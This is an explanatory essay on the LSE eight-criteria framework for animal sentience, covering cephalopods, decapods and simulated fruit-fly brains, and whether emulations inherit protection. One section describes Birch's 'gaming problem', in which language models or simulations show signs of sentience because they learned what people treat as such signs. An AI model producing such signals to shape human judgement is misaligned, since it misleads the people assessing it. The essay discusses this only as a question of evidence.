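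The eight criteria for sentience were checked against animals whose sentience, or lack of it, most people already agree on. Laboratory rats satisfy all eight, while jellyfish and sea anemones don't convincingly satisfy any. The check is sensible, but it can't show that the criteria sort the animals in between correctly.

### From evidence to grades

Birch and colleagues rated their confidence that each group of animals satisfied or failed each criterion. "Very high" confidence meant the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. "High" meant they were convinced, though some doubt remained, and "medium" meant concerns about the reliability of the evidence kept them from being more confident. "Low" meant there was little evidence either way. "Very low" and "no confidence" meant the evidence was seriously inadequate or missing.

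The grade depends on how many criteria a group satisfies with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight count as "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six as "strong", three or four as "substantial", and two as "some". With one or none, sentience is "unknown or unlikely". It is unknown when research has not settled the remaining criteria, and unlikely when good research has shown that the animal fails them.

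| Group | Criteria satisfied with high or very high confidence | Total | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopods | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 7 | Very strong |
| Cuttlefish | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 4 | Substantial |
| Squid and similar cephalopods | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 4 | Substantial |
| Nautiloids | 1 | 1 | Unknown |
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | Strong |
| Anomuran crabs, including hermit crabs | 1, 2, 6 | 3 | Substantial |
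| Astacid lobsters and crayfish | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 1, 2 | 2 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | 1, 2 | 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | 1 | Unknown |

Octopods fall short of a perfect score only on trade-offs, where confidence is medium. Under the scheme, a group that scores seven or eight clearly merits protection, and further research into whether it is sentient is not urgent.

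True crabs meet five of the criteria. Confidence is low that their nociceptors connect to integrative brain regions and that they make trade-offs, and very low that they value pain relief. The last score reflects a lack of studies rather than evidence that crabs refuse painkillers. Passantino and colleagues found no report of anyone offering a decapod the choice. Confidence is very high on the fourth criterion despite the trouble with morphine, since evidence from other drugs or a crab's own neurotransmitters can also satisfy it.

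Nautiloids, the shelled cephalopods, meet one criterion with high confidence, the presence of nociceptors. That confidence rests partly on evolutionary reasoning and studies of other molluscs. Penaeid shrimps, which people farm in large numbers, also meet one criterion with high confidence. They are the only decapods in the table without high confidence for integrative brain regions.

### Protecting animals nobody has studied

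A government that relied only on the grades could protect octopods and true crabs but not nautiloids and penaeid shrimps. Birch and colleagues advised against this and recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods.

Birch and colleagues argue that, for consistency, the law should protect invertebrates by generalising from a few well-studied species, "within reason", as it already does for all vertebrates. There are roughly 15,000 species of decapod and 750 of cephalopod, and scientists have tested very few of them for signs of sentience. If every species needed its own evidence, almost all would be classed as "unknown". The same is true of mammals, since much of the evidence on them comes from the laboratory rat, yet nobody concludes that the sentience of an unstudied species of vole is an open question.

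This step has more effect on which species are covered than the scores do, because it brings in thousands of species that the criteria would leave out if applied one species at a time. It also reverses the government's 1993 approach, which protected the common octopus but not its relatives.

The evidence was generalised from a few species of crab to all true crabs, and then from crabs to all other decapods. The grading scheme builds in the first step by scoring whole groups. The second step needs more justification. The scheme allows evidence from related animals to count in favour of a group that meets three or four criteria, but it has no such provision for a group that meets only one. Penaeid shrimps meet only one, so the case for them rests on the argument from consistency, not on their grade.

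Penaeid shrimps are also distant relatives of crabs. Biologists divide the decapods into two suborders. Penaeid shrimps belong to Dendrobranchiata, and every decapod in the table with a score above one belongs to the other suborder, Pleocyemata. Crump, Browning and colleagues published the decapod part of the work in a journal in 2022, and it drew nearly thirty commentaries, including Gary Comstock's *Pain in Pleocyemata, but not in Dendrobranchiata?*

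Defenders of the broad line can reply that the vertebrate line relies on an extrapolation at least as large, from rats to hagfish. That is a good reply to anyone who accepts the vertebrate line, but someone who doubts that hagfish feel anything could take it as a reason to shorten both lists.

The comparison with cephalopods is more persuasive for decapods as a whole. True crabs score higher than squid and cuttlefish, which British and European law already protected in laboratories. Birch and colleagues found no dramatic difference between the two bodies of evidence and concluded that animal welfare law should cover decapods if it covered cephalopods. They also advised Defra to treat both groups as passing the strict test in the Animal Welfare Act 2006. The government included both in the Sentience Act but did not extend the 2006 Act to them.

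### The cephalopods reassessed

The same five researchers (Schnell, Browning and colleagues) later reviewed the evidence on cephalopods again. In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, they examined over 120 studies and aimed to include all the relevant evidence up to 2024.

The seventh criterion became harder to meet. Simple associative learning can apparently happen unconsciously in people, so an animal now has to do more than link two stimuli that overlap in time. It might, for example, learn across a gap between the stimuli or learn a new action to avoid harm. High confidence now also requires high-quality evidence that is clearly stronger than any contrary evidence, whereas in 2021 the reviewers only had to be convinced. "No research found" replaced the two lowest confidence levels.

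None of the totals changed under the stricter test. Octopuses still satisfy seven criteria, cuttlefish and squid four, and nautiluses one. This is mildly reassuring, though it would be more so if a different team had done the scoring. The nautilus result also shows how slowly gaps in the evidence are filled. Nautiluses had been protected in European laboratories for over a decade, and there was still too little research to say whether they are sentient.

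### Are the criteria independent?

Adding up criteria makes most sense if each one adds new information, but some of these overlap. The third criterion requires nerve pathways from nociceptors to integrative brain regions, so any animal that meets it also meets the first two, which require nociceptors and integrative brain regions. That is enough for "substantial evidence of sentience" without any behavioural evidence. In the foreword to the LSE review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton wondered whether the fourth and eighth criteria also overlap, since both involve painkillers. Elizabeth Irvine's commentary on Crump and colleagues is titled *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*.

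The overlap affects the ranking. If the first three criteria counted as one, octopods would drop from seven to five, and squid and cuttlefish from four to two. True crabs would still have three from drug effects, self-protection and learning, however their anatomy was judged. Correcting for the overlap would therefore make the EU's decision to protect squid but not crabs look worse.

Schnell and colleagues reply that they designed the list to limit double counting. An influential rival list of 17 criteria has separate entries for animals that give themselves painkillers and animals that accept a disadvantage to get them, while the eight-criterion list counts both under one criterion. Birch and colleagues also call the grades a rule of thumb, and chose not to weight the criteria numerically because the weights would be somewhat arbitrary.

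However, a simple count also weights the criteria, because it gives each one equal weight. This does little harm when experts read the evidence and treat the total as a summary. It would matter more if a regulator used the total as a threshold, because a group could then cross the line by meeting overlapping criteria.

### Does missing evidence ever count against an animal?

The table in the LSE review has ten groups and eight criteria, which makes 80 judgements. In 32 of them, Birch and colleagues had high or very high confidence that the group satisfied the criterion. The other 48 were uncertain, and in none did they have high confidence that a group failed. A critic could reasonably ask what an animal would have to do to fail. Kristin Andrews raised a similar worry in the title of another commentary, *Does the sentience framework imply all animals are sentient?*

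Birch and colleagues answer that Defra chose these animals because they already seemed plausible candidates, and that jellyfish might well have failed many of the criteria. Since they also say that people should not assume an animal is sentient if repeated, careful research has found no convincing evidence of it, the scheme allows for an animal to fail, at least in principle.

They are also right that treating every gap as a failure would be worse. Crabs would then fail the eighth criterion because nobody had offered them a painkiller, and a company could keep an animal unprotected by never funding research on it. But the scores partly measure how much attention scientists have paid to a group. Octopods, which score highest, are also among the most studied, so a low score should prompt more experiments rather than less concern.

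### Sceptics about fish and invertebrates

Some scientists reject this kind of evidence more generally. In people, the brain region most closely linked to conscious experience is the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of tissue. All mammals have one. Birds, which are also widely considered sentient, have a structure with similar connections, the dorsal pallium. Fish have nothing that closely resembles the neocortex, and the neuroscientist Brian Key has argued on such grounds that they probably don't feel pain. Invertebrate brains differ even more. Key, Deborah Brown and Edgar Walters were among those who wrote commentaries on Crump and colleagues. Walters's was titled *Strong inferences about pain in invertebrates require stronger evidence*.

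Birch and colleagues respond that a cephalopod's eye has a very different structure from a mammal's, yet nobody infers that cephalopods are blind. Sight evolved in more than one way, and feelings may have too. This analogy shows that a different brain doesn't rule out sentience, but it can't establish that an animal is sentient. Scientists can test whether an octopus sees by checking whether it responds to what is in front of it, but no comparable test exists for whether it feels.

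The Animal Procedures Committee relayed the view of researchers in the field that cephalopods and decapods meet many of the criteria scientists generally accept as evidence of pain. The researchers argued that either these animals can feel pain or the criteria are wrong, and that if the criteria are wrong, the case that many other animals feel pain is weaker too.

A sceptic can accept that conclusion for fish and still support protecting mammals, because the case for mammals also rests on their brains being like ours. But that position would mean redrawing the vertebrate line as well as the invertebrate one. A law that required a neocortex would protect a laboratory mouse but not a zebrafish or an octopus, and its drafters would have to decide whether a bird's dorsal pallium was similar enough to a neocortex to qualify.

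## Scoring a simulated brain against the eight criteria

Birch and colleagues wrote the eight criteria for living animals, but a regulator could apply them to a simulated one. The adult fruit fly is the best test case, because several teams have simulated its brain and scientists have already scored the living insect. *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the criteria to six orders of insects. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six of the eight with high or very high confidence, according to a summary by Barrett, Chittka and colleagues. That is one more than true crabs met. A perfect emulation of a fly should therefore score about six. Today's simulations score far lower, and they seem to meet some of the criteria in ways that aren't evidence of feeling.

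### How the simulated flies work

The finished map of an adult female fly's brain has 139,255 neurons, as 许 (2026) noted in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, an article for China Science Daily. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the wiring into a running model with slightly fewer neurons, 127,400. It is a leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest kinds that still resembles a brain. Each neuron works like a leaky bucket. Signals from other neurons raise the level, the level sinks back if nothing more arrives, and when it reaches a mark the neuron fires and the bucket empties. In symbols:

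dv<sub>i</sub>/dt = (g<sub>i</sub> − (v<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>rest</sub>)) / T

dg<sub>i</sub>/dt = −g<sub>i</sub> / τ

g<sub>i</sub> increases by w<sub>ij</sub> each time neuron j fires

Here v<sub>i</sub> is the voltage of neuron i and g<sub>i</sub> is the signal reaching it. The resting voltage V<sub>rest</sub> is −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires at −45. The voltage decays toward rest over about 20 milliseconds (T), and the signal fades over 5 (τ). The weight w<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from j to i multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, with a minus sign if j is inhibitory. By these equations, a resting neuron fires only if signals arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

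Shiu and colleagues tuned only the 0.275 figure, took everything else from the map or from earlier work, and gave every neuron the same settings. No neuron fires until something drives it, so they ran experiments by choosing some sensory neurons, setting how fast they fired and watching which others responded.

The model worked surprisingly well. When the team made its sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in one run out of 100. They then used light to switch on neurons in living flies, and ten of the 11 cell types that the model predicted would lift the proboscis did so. Overall, 91% of the 164 tested predictions were right, or 84% without a large batch in which most cell types were expected to do nothing.

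Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a version with a body. In Eon's March 2026 video, the virtual fly follows invisible taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes information between the brain model and a physics simulation of an 87-jointed fly body.

A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Eon reads the activity of a few of them in its brain model and uses it to set the simulated fly's speed and direction or to start a routine such as grooming. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the leg joints. Eon compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron it used should affect the body. It also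 calls the model's vision somewhat "decorative" because what the simulated fly sees has little effect on what it does.

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps a male fly's whole central nervous system. This includes the nerve cord, the fly's rough equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries commands to the body and sensory signals back. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), counted 166,691 neurons. The map is the largest brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*.

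Hobbyists soon had simulated flies playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked for the code and concluded that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on a single track, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Other hobbyists had trained a very flexible program on top of the connectome, which Mineault thought made the connectome irrelevant.

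### Anatomy that comes with the copy

The first three criteria are nociceptors, integrative brain regions and connections between them. A simulation can appear to meet all three simply because it copies the wiring of an animal that does.

A nociceptor in an animal is a sensor that fires only when a stimulus is strong enough to threaten damage. Nothing in the 2024 brain model does this. All its neurons have the same threshold, no heat or pressure reaches them, and the experimenter sets how fast the sensory ones fire. If one of them is called a nociceptor, the label refers to the function of the corresponding neuron in the fly. To qualify as a nociceptor itself, a simulated neuron would have to respond to something in a simulated world, such as the force on a leg, and start firing only as the force approached a harmful level. Schnell and colleagues add that some real nociceptors respond only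 after chemicals from damaged tissue have sensitised them, so a thorough model would need tissue that can be damaged.

The brain model's closest equivalent to nociceptors is its set of bitter-taste neurons, which warn a fly of possible poisons. But the definition Schnell and colleagues use limits nociceptors to the somatosensory system, which handles touch, temperature and pain rather than taste. Signals from an injured leg reach the brain through the nerve cord, which the female brain map leaves out. So the model could fail this criterion simply because the scan stopped at the neck. A model built on the male map has the missing wiring, but its builders still have to provide sensory input to those neurons.

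A copy of a brain also includes its integrative regions. In the fly, one of these is the mushroom body, which is important for learning and memory. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) maps its wiring in detail. Any simulation of the whole fly brain will include those neurons, but they may not integrate anything when the program runs. A modeller can test this by stimulating two senses at once. Shiu and colleagues did something similar with two tastes. In their model, sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common, and the two together drove the proboscis more strongly than either alone. This is a kind of integration, but the criterion requires information from different senses.

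A wiring diagram may be better at ruling out integration than at confirming it. In a comment on the summary by Barrett and colleagues, Meghan Barrett cites Elizabeth Irvine's judgement that the roundworm *C. elegans* has no integrative brain region. Barrett has reasonably high confidence that the worm fails this criterion, because its connectome is complete and leaves no unstudied part of the animal where such a region could be.

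A wiring map is not enough to check the third criterion, connections. One fly neuron may connect to hundreds of others, so a computer searching the map will probably find a path between almost any two neurons, and that path may carry no useful signal. Shiu and colleagues found an example in the circuit that makes flies groom their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78, so a check of the wiring alone would count both as connected. In the model, the group with 103 synapses drove the grooming neuron strongly, while the group with 78 hardly affected it. Recordings from living flies matched this. The likely reason is that the weaker group also excites three inhibitory neurons, which cancel its effect.

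If copied wiring were enough to meet all three anatomical criteria, a connectome file would earn the LSE grade of "substantial evidence of sentience" before anyone had run it. This is absurd, so a simulation should score on anatomy only for what its neurons do while the program is running. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, treat each criterion an insect meets as adding to the case for pain, but with a simulation, a single decision to copy the brain meets three of them at once. People who think a faithful copy inherits the original's protection can accept this rule, because their argument depends on the copying rather than on a score.

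### Painkillers for a program

The criterion on drug effects requires chemistry that connectome models mostly lack. A painkiller binds to particular receptors on particular neurons. The 2024 brain model represents chemistry only through the plus or minus sign on each connection, so a programmer can simulate a drug only by changing numbers in the model.

That makes a positive result very easy to produce. A programmer could define "morphine" as a command that halves every signal from the bitter-taste neurons. The simulated fly would respond less to bitterness, but only because the programmer had built that effect into the command. Cutting every signal in the brain would also reduce the response, but this would be no more informative than the finding that crabs went limp on real morphine. A simulated local anaesthetic has the same weakness, since silencing the sensors would abolish a simple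 reflex as well as pain.

A convincing test would start with receptors placed where flies have them and binding strengths measured in a laboratory. The modeller would then add the drug and look for an effect that nobody had programmed. For example, the simulated fly might stop guarding an injured leg but still walk and feed normally.

The missing chemistry already causes errors. Living flies need a cell type called Usnea to start feeding, but Usnea made no difference in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, a kind of chemical messenger, so they reduced the activity of a gene needed to process neuropeptides in those cells. The flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced. If a fly's response to painkillers depends on messengers like these, a connectome model will fail the criterion however accurate its wiring is.

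### Behaviour in a body

The other four criteria concern behaviour. A simulated brain can meet them only if it has a body and surroundings, and most also require things the fly models leave out, such as hunger, injury and learning.

The brain model's response to mixed tastes resembles a trade-off between threat and reward, but it is much like a simple inhibited reflex. When Shiu and colleagues activated the bitter-taste neurons along with the sugar ones, the proboscis motor neuron fired less, and strong bitterness silenced it completely. Living flies also refuse sweet food under these conditions. Birch and colleagues do not count a reflex that another stimulus only inhibits, because even sea anemones have those. In the fly, bitterness blocks the feeding pathway just before the motor neurons, and only two neurons in the model responded to both tastes, so the model has very few neurons that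 could compare them on a common scale.

Hungry living flies are less likely than well-fed ones to jump away from extreme heat. Decapitated flies can still jump, but hunger no longer makes a difference, so the brain must be involved in the decision. The 2024 model has no hunger and cannot reproduce this. Eon's fly has no hunger either, and Eon had not yet given its body an escape response, so it could not trade escaping danger against getting food.

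Other software meets this criterion far too easily. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A student might set food at plus five and an electric shock at minus three, and the program would soon learn when a meal is worth a shock. It can compare the two because the student put them on a common scale. For a simulated fly, a regulator would need to know where the comparison takes place and whether that part of the simulation came from the fly.

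Eon's grooming fly comes closest to wound-directed behaviour. Virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and the copied circuit passes the signal to the grooming neurons, which start a grooming routine. The middle step is an achievement of the brain model. However, the criterion requires signs that the animal represents where it is hurt. Dust is harmless, and Eon decided in advance where it would register and which routine would follow. A better test would damage the simulated body at a place nobody had planned for and see whether a leg reached for it. The evidence would be stronger if another leg took over when that one was missing.

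Learning is the criterion that the simulated brain most clearly fails. The connections in the 2024 model have fixed strengths, so it would respond to the thousandth bitter drop just as it did to the first. Some of the game-playing flies got better with practice, but in a typical project of that kind, an outside algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the score improves. That is closer to tuning an engine than to a fly learning to avoid a smell that came with a shock.

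The simulated fly would meet the criterion only if its own connections changed while it was running, preferably by rules measured in real flies. Learning to link two events separated by a gap in time would be stronger evidence than simple association. Here too, ordinary reinforcement learning satisfies much of the criterion's wording, because it is designed to find new ways to avoid a penalty.

The last criterion is valuing pain relief, which Birch and colleagues find particularly compelling in animals. It is weak evidence in software, because video-game characters have sought out health packs for decades and a programmer can make a wounded character put this ahead of everything else with one line of code. Without such programming, this would probably be the hardest of the eight criteria for a brain simulation to meet, since it requires a lasting injury, a working drug and usually the ability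 to learn what the drug does. Barrett notes that there is hardly any research on it even in living insects. A simulated fly that met the criterion before a real one did would most likely have been programmed to.

### A provisional scorecard

The scores below are the author's own, not findings of the LSE team or the modellers. "Low" and "medium" are levels of confidence that a model meets the criterion. "Fails" means that the model, as its developers describe it, lacks something the criterion requires.

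| Criterion | Brain model, 2024 | Eon's fly, March 2026 | Game-playing flies, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Low: bitter taste only | Low: bitter taste only | Low: more nerves copied, little for them to sense |
| Integrative brain regions | Medium: combines two tastes | Medium: vision arrives but has little effect | Low: copied, function unclear |
| Connections | Low | Low | Low |
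| Drug effects | Fails: no drug chemistry | Fails: no drug chemistry | Low: no evidence |
| Trade-offs | Fails: one taste blocks another | Fails: no hunger or escape | Low: no evidence |
| Flexible self-protection | Fails: no body | Fails: preset grooming routine | Low: no evidence |
| Associative learning | Fails: fixed connections | Fails: learning largely missing | Low: training from outside |
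| Valuing pain relief | Fails | Fails | Low: no evidence |
| **Met with high confidence** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

No model earns a point, while the living insect earns six. A score of zero puts an animal in the grade "unknown or unlikely", and for the first two models "unlikely" is more accurate. Software can fail a criterion far more clearly than an animal can, because anyone who can read the code can see whether it contains a rule for learning.

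The game-playing flies get "low" rather than "fails" because they are a mixed collection, and Mineault could not find the code for all of them. The ratings in Eon's column are based on the company's own description. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, complained in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that Eon had not published exactly how it built its fly.

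### The worm that walked like a fly

Regulators have good reason to hesitate before relying on behaviour, because the digital sphinx, a worm connectome, walked in a fly's body. They might still prefer behaviour to anatomy, since a team can copy anatomy without showing that it works.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, began the project with colleagues in December 2025. When Eon announced in March 2026 that it had "uploaded" a fly, Brunton hurried to finish and worked on the preprint during a flight to a conference. Brunton had also reviewed several grant applications proposing similar simulations.

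The worm's neurons received signals from the fly's body through arbitrary connections, and an artificial network turned their output into leg movements. The team trained this network by deep reinforcement learning. The program scored how closely the simulated body's movement matched that of real flies, and an algorithm adjusted the network to raise the score.

The settings of the worm's neurons stayed fixed, so all the learning took place in the artificial network. The worm's neurons probably served as what engineers call a reservoir, a source of varied signals that a trained network can combine into almost any pattern. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons contain enough randomness for this to work.

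The eLife reviewers of *The digital sphinx* welcomed its warning but found gaps in the experiment. One pointed out that Brunton's team had not tried replacing the worm's network with a randomly connected one. Two others noted that worms crawl rhythmically. Flies also walk rhythmically, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm from the worm. One of these two reviewers suspected that getting the worm's brain to steer a fly by sight would be harder.

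These fair objections limit the result. It shows that trained walking is poor evidence about the brain in the middle, but not which other behaviours would be as easy to produce. Walking is also not among the eight criteria. But tending a wound is a movement too, and a team could record flies doing it and train a simulated body to match. Nothing about the sphinx suggests that the brain in the middle would have to be a fly's or feel anything.

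Brunton's team knew that their model was meaningless because they had deliberately put the wrong brain in it. If they had used a fly's connectome and sensible connections to the senses, could they have told from the results whether the brain was contributing to the animal's movement? Of the reviewers' questions, this one matters most for regulation, because an inspector visiting a laboratory would usually face that harder case, in which the species is labelled correctly and the animal moves as it should.

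Eon's fly is such a case. Turaga said that any random network joined to the same body this way might walk, and that without more details nobody could tell whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random network. Shiu agreed that the model was not a full copy of a fly. The Transmitter reported that Eon had used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon Systems describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. On either account, the leg movements came from trained components outside the copied brain.

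The 2024 brain model does better because nobody trained it to feed, and its response to sugar almost always disappeared when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths. The reviewers wanted this kind of control from Brunton's team.

### The gaming problem

Birch describes a similar difficulty with language models, which he calls the gaming problem. These models learn from human writing, including a great deal about pain, so they can describe pain convincingly whether or not they feel any. More generally, once a system or its designer learns what people treat as a sign of sentience, the system may come to show the sign for that reason. Birch recommends discounting any sign we have reason to think has been gamed. Gaming can occur without dishonesty, as when Brunton's team got fly-like walking by rewarding it.

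Discounting these indicators in software may look unfair. Schnell and colleagues insist that scientists who accept an indicator of sentience in mammals should also accept it in other animals. A defender of simulated flies could add that an indicator accepted in a fly should count in a simulated fly.

That step is unreliable because an indicator is evidence of feeling only when feeling is among the best explanations for it. When a rat guards a wound, pain is among the best explanations. Evolution selected the behaviour because it aided survival, not because it looked like pain to observers, and feelings may be part of how the animal survives. When a program guards a wound after training on recordings of wounded flies, the training fully explains the behaviour, so the behaviour is not evidence for or against feeling.

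Some sceptics argue that if programs can behave adaptively without feeling anything, a living fly's behaviour is weaker evidence that it feels pain. Adamo (2019) cites work in artificial intelligence suggesting that fairly simple circuits can produce adaptive behaviour without subjective experience, and concludes that insects probably don't feel pain. The argument is strongest when the evidence for pain is simple behaviour and weaker when a fly's response to heat changes with hunger, although a determined programmer could probably reproduce that too.

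Brain simulations are easier than language models to test on things they weren't trained for. A language model's training text covers almost everything people have said about pain, so it is very hard to think of a question that the training could not have prepared it for. The sphinx was trained only on walking. A team that keeps good records can list what it trained a simulated fly to do, and an inspector can then test something else.

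To assess artificial intelligence, Birch looks beneath behaviour for what he calls deep computational markers. According to some theories, consciousness depends on a certain kind of information processing. In global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. If a program developed such a workspace without anyone deliberately building it in, Birch would treat the program as a sentience candidate, because no designer could have added the workspace to impress people.

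Built-in features can still be evidence of consciousness. If global workspace theory is true, a workspace that engineers installed should produce consciousness as reliably as one that emerged by accident. A regulator who ignored everything built in would miss a conscious machine that a company had built deliberately. So it makes more sense to discount built-in behaviour, which can be produced in many ways, than a built-in mechanism that is sufficient for consciousness under some theory.

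Signs of sentience in a copied brain fall somewhere between built-in and discovered. Someone who emulates a fly's connectome deliberately copies all its circuits, but doesn't select them for looking like signs of sentience. If one of those circuits turned out to weigh hunger against heat in the running program, gaming would be a poor explanation.

### Evidence that would count

The most useful evidence would be behaviour that nobody trained the simulation to show and that depends on the copied circuits. The 2024 brain model has already provided a small example, though it concerns taste and not pain. Earlier research had linked a set of fly taste neurons, known by their receptor Ir94e, to an attraction to low levels of salt. In the model, activating these neurons suppressed feeding, an effect that nobody knew about and so could not have programmed in. Shiu and colleagues then activated the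 same neurons in living flies, which became less willing to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar water but still did so for strong sugar water, a difference the model had also shown.

The same approach could work for wound-tending. A team would build a simulated fly without using recordings of flies grooming or guarding injuries. Someone else would then damage the simulated body and compare its behaviour with that of living flies hurt in the same place. If the behaviour matched, they would repeat the test with the connections shuffled, and again with a worm's connectome in place of the fly's. If the shuffled brain tended the wound just as well, the behaviour would not depend on the fly's wiring.

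They could also silence particular neurons in the simulation and in living flies, and check whether the behaviour broke down in the same way. Shiu and colleagues did this for drinking. In their model, six cell types were necessary for a fly to extend its proboscis to water. Silencing each type in living flies reduced the response for five of the six.

A simulation that has had some training can still provide good evidence if the test measures something it wasn't trained on. 许 describes a network based on the fly's visual system that researchers trained to detect moving objects in videos. The activity of its individual neurons then matched recordings from real flies. In November 2026, members of the same group, at Janelia, presented a model that connects the map of the nerve cord to each of a fly's 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted it to walk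 left or right, neurons running down from the brain showed patterns like those in living flies, and activating those neurons made it turn. If recordings of those neurons played no part in the training, these results are better evidence than realistic walking, because most ways of moving six legs correctly don't use the right neurons.

The untrained fly model by Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues avoids the problem of trained movement. But it provides no evidence about pain until somebody gives it a way to be injured and tests how it responds.

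To use such tests, a regulator would need the code and a full record of the training, which companies may be reluctant to hand over. Publishing the tests in advance would also bring back the gaming problem, because teams could train for them. To prevent this, the inspector would have to choose where to injure the simulated fly after its builders had finished changing it.

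## Whether a copy inherits the protection due to its species

With a species threshold, regulators would not have to test each emulated animal for signs of feeling. If the law protects mice, they would treat an emulated mouse as a mouse, without checking whether it tends its wounds. This shortcut makes sense only if a copy of a sentient animal is also sentient, or at least has a fair chance of being so.

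### Why a copy might feel what the original feels

The main argument for inheritance comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Injury causes pain, for example, and pain makes an animal pull away, guard the wound and avoid the place in future. For a functionalist, anything that plays the same role is also pain, whatever it is made of. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) traces this idea to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, who argued that pain could occur in human neurons or in "Martian hydraulics". The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a stricter principle, organisational invariance, which holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained causal structure have the same mental states. If this is right, and mice feel pain, an emulation that reproduces a mouse brain's causal structure also feels pain.

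Chalmers supported the principle with a thought experiment. The neuroscientist Anil Seth describes and criticises it in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). A surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts, each of which responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The person's behaviour, including what they say about their feelings, never changes. If the finished silicon brain felt nothing, the person's experience must have either vanished with a single swap or faded gradually while they went on describing it as vivid. Both seem hard to believe, so it looks more likely that the silicon brain feels.

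The philosopher Ned Block replies that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If consciousness depends on living tissue, the person's experience does change during the operation. They needn't notice, because an experience can change without the person experiencing the change.

Most specialists in digital minds agree with Chalmers about the general possibility. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked 67 of them how likely it is that a computer system could have subjective experience in principle. The median answer was 90%, and the most common was 100%. People who think digital minds are impossible are probably less likely to become specialists in them, which may have raised the median. "In principle" covers any computer anyone could ever build, so a respondent could answer 90% and still doubt that a particular mouse emulation feels anything.

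### Sandberg's principle and Birch's rule

In 2014 Sandberg proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. His principle of assuming the most is to presume that an emulation could have any mental property its original has, and to treat it accordingly. He had suggested the same thing in a talk in New York where, according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he said it might be best to assume that "any emulated system could have the same mental processes" as its original, and proposed giving virtual painkillers to virtual mice. Sandberg doesn't claim that emulated mice feel pain, but his principle in effect puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to treat them as if they didn't.

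Birch asks for more evidence. His 2024 rule concerns a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse that moves around a virtual environment or, in a robot body, a real one. He would call the emulation a sentience candidate if it "produces the same behavioural profile" that made the animal a candidate. For a fly, that profile would include learning to avoid harm and weighing harm against hunger.

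The principle and the rule give the same result for an emulated mouse that has a body and behaves like a mouse, but not when there is no behaviour to observe. Suppose a laboratory runs a complete mouse brain without a body and stimulates the neurons that would normally report a burnt paw. Sandberg's principle covers this emulation because of what it copies. Birch's rule doesn't settle the case, since the emulation has no body with which to respond to the injury. He offers the rule as only one way to qualify, so an emulation that doesn't meet it could still qualify. The same problem arises if a model runs too slowly for anyone to observe it learning.

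If a regulator treated Birch's rule as the only trigger for oversight, laboratories would have a reason to leave the body out of an emulation. An emulation that could neither escape nor show distress would then have no oversight.

Birch would presumably object to that, because he wants doctors to assume that unresponsive patients can feel. He describes Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill at 26 with an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed that she was unconscious and didn't explain her feeding tube to her. After she recovered, she recalled holding her breath to get away from the pain when they suctioned her airway. But doctors who assume that a patient like her can feel know that she has a living human brain, which felt things before the illness. Extending the assumption to a silent emulation takes for granted that the copy was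 ever able to feel.

Some of Birch's other evidence doesn't depend on behaviour. He would count a neural organoid, a small piece of lab-grown brain tissue, as a sentience candidate if it had a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that produced cycles of sleep and waking. By extension, an inspector could check whether the brainstem in a mouse emulation produces such cycles. A fly has no brainstem, but Birch told the 80,000 Hours podcast that part of the bee brain, the central complex, works much like the vertebrate midbrain.

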